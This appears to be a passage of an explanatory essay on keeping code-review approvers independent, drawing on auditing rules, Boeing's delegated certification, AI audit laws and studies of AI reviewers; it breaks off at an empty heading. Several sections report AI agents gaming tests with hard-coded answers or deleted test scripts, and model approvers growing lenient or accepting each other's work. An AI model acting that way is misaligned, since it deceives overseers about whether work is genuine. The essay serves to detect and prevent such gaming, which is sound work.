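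Another review is under way. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, plans to update the staff answers, align the PCAOB's rules with the SEC's and then possibly revise Rule 2-01. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), a proposal will come in 2027 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) quotes Hohl as saying of the PCAOB, "They don't need their own rules." Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that he denies any plan to weaken the standards.

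### Rules for people who check from inside

Most approvers would fail Rule 2-01, because it bars an auditor from working for the client, and an approver usually has the same employer as the team behind the proposer. Other rules and standards are closer to the approver's situation.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code covers accountants inside companies as well as outside auditors, identifies five threats to independence. A self-interest threat comes from a financial or other stake in the result, and a self-review threat comes from judging one's own earlier work. An advocacy threat arises when the accountant promotes the client's position. A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship that makes the accountant too accepting of the client's work, and an intimidation threat comes from actual or perceived pressure.

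The SEC's introductory note doesn't mention familiarity or intimidation, but both matter for approvers. A reviewer who gets a complaint from the release manager after every rejection faces intimidation, even on a fixed salary. Familiarity can develop between an approver and a proposer that is usually right, even when nobody behaves badly. The agents that relaxed their evidence rule after a few rounds of feedback are an example, if the term "familiarity" can apply to a model.

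IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs), divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence means that people who did not develop the system review it, forming their own understanding of the problem and using their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to an organisation separate from the developers, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the review budget, so they cannot stop a review by cutting its funds.

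IEEE 1012 also describes weaker arrangements. In one, reviewers give up some technical independence and work closely with the developers to give faster feedback. In another, they are part of the development organisation and have little independence of any kind. A team can use these categories to state exactly what it is giving up. But the standard defines financial independence in terms of budgets, so a reviewer with a protected budget could still earn a bonus whenever the project ships.

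The European Union addresses this kind of pay in Decision 768/2008/EC, a template for its product-safety laws. Many of those laws rely on notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to assess products before sale. The template bars notified bodies from tying the pay of their top managers and assessors to the results of assessments or the number carried out.

The second restriction is easy to overlook because an approver who earns the same amount for every verdict has no direct reason to prefer approval. The payment therefore doesn't change the threshold for rejection. But like a reward for each approval, it raises c, the cost of an inspection, so the approver reads less and, because gaming is rare, accepts what it hasn't read. A daily quota of reviews would have much the same effect.

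Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose high-risk AI system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body must not help design the system or sell consultancy that would conflict with its judgment, and it needs documented procedures to protect its impartiality. The article as adopted has no equivalent of the sentence on assessors' pay. A regulator could probably object to pay by result under the general duty of impartiality, but the older template is clearer.

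The problem in banks is even closer to that of an approval step, because risk officers work for the same bank as the traders whose deals they can block. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, says in its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) that staff in financial and risk control must be independent, have appropriate authority and receive pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. The board's implementation standards from later that year add that these employees' performance measures should be based mainly on the goals of their own function. A risk officer can therefore still earn a bonus, as long as it is for controlling risk. This is the most useful of the pay rules for a company that wants to reward its approvers for good performance.

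### The first laws on AI audits

Illinois has applied some of these rules to AI developers. On July 6, 2026, the governor signed a law that makes Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The comparable California and New York laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

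The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the results. Latham & Watkins describe the same restrictions in the enacted law. In the Senate's text, the audits begin in 2028, and each report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

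This ban on contingent fees is much like the SEC's, but it lacks some of the provisions that support the SEC's ban. The developer chooses the auditor, and the audit section in the Senate's text requires neither rotation nor appointment by a separate committee. An auditor with a fixed fee may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year.

California's approach puts more weight on employment. According to its digest, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* would bar a registered AI auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the company under audit while taking part in the audit. It would also bar the auditor from conducting an audit with a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. In 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised an earlier version as banning any financial interest "other than financial compensation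 for performing an audit". That wording leaves open whether the compensation may depend on the result, although the broader test in the later digest might prohibit such a fee.

### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Some economists think that auditors need few rules of this kind, because dishonesty would cost them too much. DeAngelo's article is the classic source for the argument. An accounting firm expects future income from each of its clients, and if others learn that it covered up for one client, it may lose income from the rest. A large firm has more to lose, so it has a stronger reason to report what it finds. The threat of lawsuits also discourages dishonesty.

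*Does Size Matter?* (2000) supports this view. Among companies possibly in financial distress, auditors were more likely to give larger clients a going-concern report, a formal warning that the company may not survive, even though larger clients pay more in fees. In a broader sample, large clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profit between years. These are correlations, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, but they count against the idea that auditors are gentler with clients who pay them more.

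In the decision rule, reputation and liability both raise L, but L is multiplied by d, the chance that someone traces the mistake to the auditor. If a company goes bankrupt after its auditor gave no warning, everyone can see it. Many gaming changes would never be exposed this way. Detection also fails when the people under inspection know what to expect. Mintz describes how staff at the accounting firm KPMG illegally obtained confidential information about PCAOB inspections to improve the firm's results. In 2022, the PCAOB disciplined the firm's former head of audit for failing to supervise them.

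Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore make a more basic objection to the argument in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They think most bad audits come from unconscious bias. Accounting involves many ambiguous judgments, and people with a stake in an ambiguous question tend to reach the answer that suits them while believing they are being fair. The threat of punishment deters people who know they are doing wrong, but it does little about a bias people don't know they have.

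Their evidence includes an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half by a company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, so even an imaginary client relationship was enough to shift the verdicts. But nobody risked a lawsuit or a career, so the experiment doesn't show how far liability would have offset the bias.

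Both sides may be right about different cases. Reputation probably works where mistakes become public and the right answer is fairly clear, while bias has more influence where a judgment is ambiguous and nobody will check it. Many verdicts on gaming changes are ambiguous and unchecked in this way. An approver who wants to finish for the day can usually persuade himself that an odd special case in the code was there for a reason.

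The objection applies only partly to models. A model may well learn to favour approval without intending to cheat, which resembles the bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe. But a penalty in training changes a model's behaviour directly, even if the model can't foresee it, whereas a penalty affects a person's verdict only if the person thinks of it beforehand. It is hard to apply the penalty to the right verdicts, because someone has to find the escapes.

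### The rules rewritten for an approver

The table translates the auditing rules, and those from IEEE 1012 and the EU template, into rules for an approval step.

| Original rule | For a human approver | For a model approver |
|---|---|---|
| No fee that depends on the finding | Keep approval counts and the pass rate out of pay, ratings and promotion | Give no training reward for accepting a change or for the proposer's pass |
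| No pay by number of assessments | Set no quota of reviews | Allow enough computing time to read the change and run checks |
| No auditing of one's own work | Bar approvers from changes they wrote or designed | Use a separate session and, where possible, a different model from the proposer's |
| No pay for selling other services | Give no bonus for the proposing team's releases | Do not select a model because it speeds up merging |
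| Appointment by an audit committee | Have someone outside the proposing team assign and replace approvers | Have the same person control the model's version, instructions and training |
| Partner rotation | Move approvers between teams at set intervals | Clear stored notes and change to a different model |
| No indemnity from the client | Count escapes against the approver even when the deadline was tight | Use confirmed escapes in training and in choosing the next model |
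| Technical independence | Have approvers study the task before the proposer's explanation | Do the same, and supply tests that the proposer cannot see |

The rule in the appointment row closes a loophole. A proposing team can get a bad change approved without influencing how anyone is rewarded if it can edit the approver's instructions, or submit the change to one model after another until one accepts it. If an approver wrongly accepts a certain gaming change one time in five, and errors are independent across attempts, five attempts get the change through about two times in three.

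Rotation is harder to apply to AI approvers. Clearing an approver's notes would remove the private relaxations of the rule that Luo and colleagues found in the agents' memories, but not a habit learned in training, because a fresh session runs the same model. Switching to a model from another developer would be closer to bringing in a new audit partner, provided the second model had not learned the same habit from a similar reward.

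A team should not copy the ban on contingent fees exactly, because it also rules out a bounty for catching a gaming change. In the previous section's example, an inspection was worth 0.084 points to the approver, enough to justify about five minutes of reading. Ending the reward for approvals while keeping the bounty raises this to 0.114 points, or nearly seven minutes. Ending both lowers it to 0.06 points, or less than four minutes. The approver would then have less reason to favour either verdict, but it would also read less, and a six-minute inspection would not be worth its time.

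Auditors can work without a reward for finding problems because they have other reasons to look for them, including lawsuits, inspections and professional pride. A team that stops rewarding the approver for passing changes has to check that the approver still has some such reason. If the team adds a reward for catching bad changes, it also needs protection against false accusations. Banning rewards for both passing and rejecting changes avoids that danger.

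### Where the comparison fails

A model has no savings from which to pay damages, and no licence or career for a regulator to take away. Laws that take back an executive's bonus after a company corrects its accounts depend on the executive having money and wanting to keep it. For a model, L exists only if somebody builds a loss into its training or into the choice of which model to use next, so a model that is no longer in training and that nobody is thinking of replacing has no L.

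The SEC relies on appearances because it cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, and nobody can rerun an audit with the same partner and a different fee. A team that uses a model as an approver can depend less on appearances because it can run this kind of test. It can give the model the same change a hundred times, tell it in half the runs that the proposer's score depends on the verdict, and compare the results. If the team trained the model, it can also check exactly what reward it used.

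Auditing rules also do little to prevent a proposer and an approver from making the same errors because they judge alike. Two partners at different firms may have had similar training, but they are still different people. A proposer and an approver that run on the same model can share blind spots even when neither gains from the other's success, and separating their pay and management doesn't change this. Technical independence comes closest to helping because it requires reviewers to form their own understanding of the problem, but two copies of a model may misunderstand it in the same way.

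The main reason for caution is that auditing has never removed its central conflict of interest. As Mintz notes, companies still pay and supervise the auditors who examine them. Bazerman and his colleagues wanted fixed-term contracts that would stop a company from dismissing its auditor early or rehiring it afterwards, and a ban on auditors selling their clients any other services. American regulators adopted weaker versions of some of these ideas. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further and changed who chose and paid environmental auditors. A software company has more freedom than a securities regulator because it can assign and pay its approvers however it likes. It would be a mistake for it to copy auditing's compromise along with its rules.

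Applying any of these rules requires knowing how the approver is rewarded. An accounting firm can look up a partner's shares and bonus, but a company that buys a model may not know which verdicts the developer rewarded during training, even if their contract creates no conflict of interest.

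## Tracing what an approver is rewarded for

A pay scheme covers only some of an approver's rewards. A reviewer on a fixed salary may hope for promotion from a manager who counts releases, and a team may have chosen its review model because it delayed fewer changes than the alternatives. Asking four questions in order should uncover most of these rewards.

1. What rises for the approver when a change passes? Take one change in the queue and compare what happens to the approver after accepting it with what happens after rejecting it. Include things that nobody calls a reward, such as a shorter queue or one argument fewer with the release manager.
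2. Who sets each item on the list? Write down a name, since the same manager is often responsible for several items.
3. Does the item also rise for the proposer, or for the people who answer for the proposer's work?
4. What does the approver gain from a correct rejection, and who would have to notice it first?

A team that begins with the third question will probably compare two pay schemes and stop there. The answers also supply the amounts in the decision rule. The answer to the first question is the reward for approving, and the answer to the fourth is what could outweigh it.

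### Where to look

A human approver's delivery targets and bonuses are usually in writing, so the main thing to check is what they measure. A target for the number of merged changes rewards approval, while a target for limiting failures in use can reward rejection.

Review-speed goals can favor approval, even though a rejection is also a verdict. If the clock stops only when a change merges, it keeps running after a rejection. The reviewer also has to read the change again when it comes back. If each reading takes ten minutes and a rejected change returns once, approving it the first time takes the reviewer ten minutes and rejecting it takes twenty. A goal for the time to first response stops the clock at either verdict, but a rejection still leads to a second reading.

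Promotion is harder to trace because the criteria tend to be vague. The records of the last few people promoted can help. If those records mostly list launches, an approver whose best work this year was stopping thirty bad changes has little that would count toward promotion.

For a model, the equivalent of past pay is the training reward, which a buyer may have to ask the developer about. The team can check which benchmark it used to choose the model and what instructions it gave the model. An instruction such as "keep the queue moving" may shift verdicts much as a reward would, even though no score is attached to it.

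If the model keeps feedback in memory, the team should check which events produce feedback. Suppose a model approver in the running example rejects 30 gaming changes and 10 genuine ones. All 40 had passed the tests, so the developers waiting for them may complain about all 40. Nobody complains about the 20 escapes until something breaks. The model's memory then contains many reasons to reject less and none to reject more. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, agents relaxed their rule even though the feedback they received was accurate.

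### Four degrees of sharing

The most direct link between proposer and approver is the same reward, as in the running example.

Correlated rewards are separate but tend to rise together. For example, the proposer's score might count passed tests while the approver's bonus depends on releasing by a certain date. An average correlation can hide how the approver's reward responds to a gaming change, which is what matters. A bonus for a quarter without outages may rise with the pass rate most of the time but fall sharply when an escape takes the service down.

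A shared selection process can produce the same result even when neither the proposer nor the approver is rewarded. Suppose one reviewer accepts all 1,000 changes in a month, while another rejects 30 gaming changes and accepts the other 970. A manager who keeps whichever reviewer accepts more will keep the first. The second loses its place for stopping 30 bad changes, even though it rejected no genuine ones. If the manager repeats this choice every quarter, the team's reviewers will become more lenient as a group even if none of them responds to an incentive.

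The least visible link is shared weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If a developer trains one model both to write changes and to judge them, rewarding it for passing tests as a writer also alters the weights it later uses to judge changes. This can happen even if its reward as an approver is faultless. To find this link, the team has to ask the four questions about every role the model has trained for.

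### A company that doubled its merged changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The target covered the whole engineering organisation, so reviewers were under the same target as the developers whose work they reviewed.

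He et al. compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used AI tools. To estimate what would have happened anyway, they looked at other developers at the company whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend, and the more cautious estimate of AI's own effect is 1.46 times. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

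The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically.

Even so, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not claim that quality did not decline.

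The merge rate can't answer that question because it largely records the approvers' own verdicts. An approver who approves changes without reading them will have a high merge rate. The small decline doesn't show stricter review either, since authors may have abandoned some of the unmerged changes.

Reverts are better evidence, but they depend on somebody noticing the fault. In the running example, suppose that people notice and revert one in ten of the gaming changes that get through. An approver who reads nothing lets in 50, five of which are reverted. An approver who catches 30 lets in 20, two of which are reverted. An approver who stops checking altogether therefore adds three reverts per thousand changes, which few teams would notice among their ordinary reverts.

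He and colleagues also looked for later repairs. After an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week than after their other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier. This test would miss a fault that someone else fixed, or that nobody had found yet.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers read AI-written changes carefully. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other work by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. A reviewer who approves without commenting may also have read the change carefully.

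It's unclear how much the shared target contributed to the thinner review. The load per reviewer also doubled, and reviewers with no stake in the target might have cut the same corners. Open-source data suggest that who submits the work matters too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI repositories from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors they call fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use.

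### Schedule pressure at Boeing

The conflict at Boeing is easier to see because the approvers work for Boeing but make decisions on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aircraft in the United States and delegates much of the work to company employees through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The Columbian reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office with 47 staff. Boeing decides these employees' pay and promotion, even though they apply the FAA's standards.

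In 2020, the FAA accused Boeing managers of harassing people to make them inspect aircraft faster and of threatening to replace them. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the agency also alleged that a manager in the unit had reported undue pressure, and that Boeing retaliated by refusing the manager an interview for a promotion. If Boeing did retaliate, the answer to the fourth question was worse than nothing, because an approver could lose a chance at promotion by objecting. HSToday reported that Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases about pressure on ODA members.

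The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, also examined how the agency had certified the 737 MAX and concluded that Boeing's ODA arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that the programme did not prevent ODA members from holding conflicting duties. In 2024, the inspector general found that the FAA had still not shown how it would resolve complaints of undue pressure, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024).

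The clearest incident is among a set of violations from September 2023 to February 2024, for which the FAA later proposed fines of $3.1 million. A Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The pressure was therefore on whether to act on a known fault, and it came from someone who would not appear on a list of the approver's own managers.

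Boeing changed its bonus criteria after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of the annual bonus in the commercial aircraft business. Under the new plan, operational measures of safety and quality would determine 60%, according to Fortune (2024). The plan covered executives and managers as well as other employees, which matters because managers can pressure approvers whatever the approvers' own bonuses depend on.

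The names of the new measures should be checked against what they count. The measures listed in a Reuters report in Business Recorder include rework, employee safety, and the completion of work needed to deliver aircraft in inventory. The last of these can still reward people for delivering aircraft.

There is little evidence on whether the new bonus helped. The pressure over the 737 MAX came before Boeing announced the bonus. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) disclosed a Boeing survey from May 2024, two months after the announcement, in which only 47% of respondents answered favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. Two months is a short time, and without an earlier figure for comparison, the survey can't show whether things were improving.

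### How reviewers come to be scored on the pass rate

A team can tie a model approver to the pass rate without meaning to. When it compares review models, the easiest number to get is the share of benchmark tasks that pass after review. Most teams compare proposers the same way, so the team ends up choosing both models by pass rate.

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes faults that a benchmark score can miss. Imbue had one agent fix a bug, a second review the fix and a third act on the review, using Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials it did not change at all. Yet the reviewer had flagged real faults, and the third agent had often repaired them. For example, one program never recorded that its setup was complete, so it repeated the setup every time its version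 number was requested. The benchmark's tests did not check for this, so the reviewer got no credit for finding it.

A reviewer's score can also fall because of other agents' mistakes. On one task, a reviewer pointed out a memory leak, a typing error and some dead code. A weaker agent that saw only a summary of the comments fixed all three, and the program still passed 16 of its 17 tests. When it saw the full comments, it rewrote code in eight files and the program passed only eight tests. A team that ranked reviewers by final score would conclude that the more thorough comments came from a worse reviewer. Imbue prevented the worst of these failures by telling the weaker agent that it could skip issues it wasn't confident about.

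Xiang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) that a reviewer can substantially lower the pass rate. They gave 116 programming problems to two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had each model review both its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to submit a complete program, which hidden tests scored. GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it repaired three failing programs but broke 13 working ones. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%.

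Xiang and colleagues recommend submitting Claude's drafts without a review. That is reasonable advice for this setup, but it has little bearing on approval, because a reviewer that could only accept or reject would not have broken any working program. The pass rate was also a crude measure of reviewing skill. In one repair, the reviewer only removed formatting marks around the code so that the evaluator could read it. Where the tests are weak, good reviewing can even lower the pass rate, as when a reviewer replaces a hard-coded answer with a genuine attempt at the problem that fails one test.

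### When the same product writes and reviews

On public code, AI reviewers mostly review changes written by their own product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 pull requests that had an AI author and at least one AI review. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. Three of the four review products that could be compared left 58% to 65% more comments on their own changes, and the fourth showed almost no difference. If sharing a product made reviewers lenient, they might comment less on its changes.

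This is weak evidence against leniency. A minority of pull requests with very many comments accounts for most of the gap, the two groups contain different kinds of change, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a fault. The study also doesn't measure the effect of a common vendor. It treats two Google products as different, and only 117 of its 45,269 cross-product pull requests paired products from the same company. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also note that public records rarely show which model a product was running, so the data can't isolate the effect of shared weights.

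The counts from Xiang and colleagues bear more directly on shared weights, because they report which models drafted and reviewed. GPT-5.5's drafts failed on 33 problems. Reviewing its own drafts, it repaired 21 of these, while Claude repaired 26. Claude's drafts failed on ten problems, and each model repaired three. A second look by the same model therefore helped, and Claude may have repaired more of GPT-5.5's drafts only because it is the stronger programmer. But these were honest mistakes. A model that learned in training to game tests might overlook the same trick as a reviewer, and this experiment would not detect that.

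### A reward map for the running example

Suppose that the team in the running example has a model that reviews each passing change and an engineer who makes the final decision. The team lead chose the same model to write the changes. The answers to the four questions might look like this:

| What rises when a change passes | Who sets it | Does it rise for the proposer? | Gain from a correct rejection | Degree |
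|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's pass-rate score | Engineering director | Yes, it is the same score | None, and the engineer loses a point | Same reward |
| Engineer's bonus for releasing on time | Engineering director | No, but the same merges raise its score | None, unless the fault would have delayed the release | Correlated rewards |
| Engineer's record of closing reviews within a day | Team lead | No, but quick approvals raise its score | None, and the change comes back | Correlated rewards |
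| Engineer's chance of promotion | Team lead | Yes, the lead keeps whatever helps the team ship | Some, if the lead hears about it | Common selector |
| Model's benchmark score, which decides whether it stays | Team lead | Yes, the lead uses the same benchmark for both | None where the tests miss the fault | Common selector |
| Model's compliance with an instruction to keep the queue moving | Team lead | No, but compliance raises its score | None | Correlated rewards |
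| Model's stored feedback from developers | Developers waiting for merges | No, but fewer rejections raise its score | None, and often a complaint | Correlated rewards |
| Model's reward in training | The company that built the model | Unknown | Unknown | Same weights |

Ending the shared pass-rate score would change only the first row. The engineer would still have a release bonus, a deadline for closing reviews, and no guaranteed reward for stopping a gaming change. The team lead's name appears in four rows, so the same questions should be asked next about the lead, whose own bonus may depend on how much the team merges. The last row should stay marked "unknown" until the model's developer answers, because a blank would suggest that the team had checked and found nothing.

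## Measuring whether an approver rejects changes that game the tests

A team can measure how an approver model behaves even if the model's training reward stays unknown. The team can plant changes in the approver's queue that game the tests in known ways, then count how many the approver accepts. That count doesn't show whether the approver failed to recognise the gaming or could have recognised it and approved the changes anyway.

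### A test in two steps

To tell these apart, the team gets two answers about every planted change.

1. It asks the approver whether the change games the tests, with nothing at stake. The answer affects neither the approver's score nor the fate of the change.
2. It puts the same change into the normal queue, under the normal rewards, and records the verdict.

Independence is then the share of recognised gaming changes that the approver rejects:

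independence = (recognised and rejected) / (recognised).

This roughly corresponds to the second factor in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. Suppose a team plants 60 changes, and an approver on a shared pass rate gives these answers:

| | Rejected in the queue | Accepted in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised when asked | 38 | 19 |
| Not recognised when asked | 1 | 2 |

The approver let 21 planted changes through, although it had recognised 19 of them as gaming the tests. It rejected the other 38 changes it recognised, so its independence is 38/57, or 67%. A team that knew only the total of 21 might buy a model that is better at spotting gaming, which could have prevented at most two of those approvals.

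The team then repeats the second step with the shared reward removed. If the approver now rejects 54 of the 57, its independence is 95%, and the difference of 28 percentage points is the estimated effect of the reward. The comparison is necessary because verdicts vary even when nothing has changed. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) ran each model three times on the same cases and found about 90% agreement between runs. An approver with that level of agreement will accept some changes it earlier recognised as gaming the tests, whatever its reward.

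The approver may have accepted some of the 19 changes without reading them, which it can do when working through a queue but not when asked directly about a change. A log of the files it opened and the commands it ran can distinguish these changes from those it read and accepted anyway. The reward can cause either behavior.

A model can answer each question in a fresh session, so its first answer can't influence its verdict. Human reviewers remember their first answer, so the team should wait several weeks before asking for their verdict. The team could also ask a random half of its reviewers the first question and record the verdicts of the other half, but this measures the group rather than any one reviewer.

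If the reward is stated in the model's instructions, the team can delete that sentence and compare the verdicts with and without it. *Context Over Content* (2026) made this kind of comparison on 1,520 responses, changing only one sentence about the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient, and their written reasoning did not mention the sentence. Reading an approver's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its verdicts.

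A reward from training is harder to remove, because the team needs a copy of the model that never received it. If the approvers are people, the team can put randomly chosen reviewers on fixed pay. Switching off the reward for an approver that has already adapted to it may understate the reward's effect, since the agents in Cahyono's experiment often kept accepting each other's work after their reward ended.

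### Changes with reliable labels

The most reliable way to know that a change games the tests is to create it deliberately. The team takes a real task and has a model write a patch that passes the visible tests without doing the task. The team also writes a hidden test that this patch fails. It then pairs the patch with a genuine solution to the same task that passes both the visible and hidden tests and is similar in length and style. Without this matching, an approver could score well by rejecting every long patch.

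In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to machine learning. In one of their tasks, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. A hidden test set contained only new users or devices. Solutions that used the lookup scored well on the public data and much worse on the hidden data, and this gap provides a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

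Some of the genuine changes should look suspicious. Deshpande and colleagues had a model write 268 coding sessions with gaming and 249 without, and asked for honest sessions that would take some thought to clear. Three software engineers accepted about 81% of the sessions they reviewed.

Labels are less certain for changes that agents produced on their own. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,810 passing runs at the company Scale AI. One model gave a label, a second argued for the opposite label, and another model settled disagreements. A run counted as deliberate gaming only if evidence showed how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so on purpose, and that the bypass affected its grade or was meant to.

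Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 34 about whether the pass was legitimate, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other. The models' labels matched theirs on all 31 runs where the two researchers had chosen the same detailed label, although those were probably the easier runs.

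A labeller also needs to see what determined the reward. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the reported outcome labelled 36.4% of cases correctly, worse than a coin toss. The labeller's accuracy also needs to be checked on new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

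### Hidden tests, model judges and edited files

*EvilGenie* (November 2025, revised in May 2026) compared three ways to detect gaming and had people review the cases that any of them flagged. The first was to hold back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and run them after the agent had finished. The second was to have model judges read the problem and the submitted code. The third was to check for edited or deleted test files.

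The held-out tests added little. On the 145 clear problems, nine submissions from the three commercial agents passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Two of these had hard-coded answers, three used shortcuts that worked for only some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts passed every held-out test.

This is weaker evidence against hidden tests than it may seem, because the held-out tests were a random sample from the same suite and shared its gaps. SpecBench's hidden tests were not a random sample, and they exposed many more failures. A team should write its hidden tests to cover what the visible ones leave out.

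A check for edited files found that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleted the test script six times and modified it once. Its solution was correct each time. The edits broke the rules of the exercise but did not produce a gaming change as defined here, so an edited test file is a reason to look more closely at a change but is not enough to label it as gaming.

The judges did best. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the submissions used to compare judges included only four hard-coded solutions to clear problems, and a judge could catch all four yet miss nearly half of such solutions in a larger sample. People also only spot-checked the submissions that nothing had flagged, so some misses may not have been found. On nine ambiguous problems, whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms.

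Judges do worse on longer and more varied work. In the January 2026 study by Deshpande and colleagues, sessions averaged 26 messages and covered 54 kinds of gaming. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and 63% when it could compare several sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed much of the gaming. Models also tended to clear a session because the user had accepted the work, so an approver may likewise approve a change because of a pass signal. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume that its approver detects gaming just because it did well on short programming problems.

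### Uncertainty and false rejections

In the worked example, the approver failed to recognise 3 of 60 planted changes, or 5%. The Wilson interval shows how far the true rate might be from that figure. For an observed share p among n cases, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 out of 60, the interval runs from about 2% to 14%. The team can't claim that its approver recognises 95% of gaming, only that it probably recognises at least 86% of gaming like the planted changes.

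An approver that rejects everything would have perfect independence, so the team has to count false rejections as well. Suppose it also submits 60 matched genuine changes. The approver rejects 2 of them under the shared reward and 6 with the reward removed. Applied to the running example, with 50 gaming and 950 genuine changes a month, the results are:

| | Planted changes accepted | Escapes per month | Genuine changes rejected | False rejections per month |
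|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 21 of 60 | 17.5 | 2 of 60 | 32 |
| Reward removed | 5 of 60 | 4.2 | 6 of 60 | 95 |

Removing the shared reward prevents about 13 escapes and adds about 63 false rejections. If an escape does nine times as much harm as a genuine change does good, preventing those escapes is worth about 120 genuine changes, which outweighs the added false rejections. But the false-rejection rate was measured at 6 out of 60, and its confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%. At 20%, the approver would reject about 190 genuine changes a month, and keeping the shared reward would be better. Genuine changes are 19 times as common as gaming ones here, so a small error in the false-rejection rate matters more than a similar error in the escape rate, and the test set should therefore contain more genuine changes than planted ones.

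Measuring low error rates requires especially large sets of changes. With 60 genuine changes, one false rejection gives a rate of 1.7%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, an approver would have to accept about 300 genuine changes without rejecting any.

If approvers give a suspicion score instead of a plain verdict, the team can set them all to the same false-rejection rate before comparing them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this for model judges that score suspicion from 0 to 10. Because judges use different parts of the scale, it sets each judge's threshold so that the judge flags 5% of the honest work in a separate dataset.

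### How many changes a comparison needs

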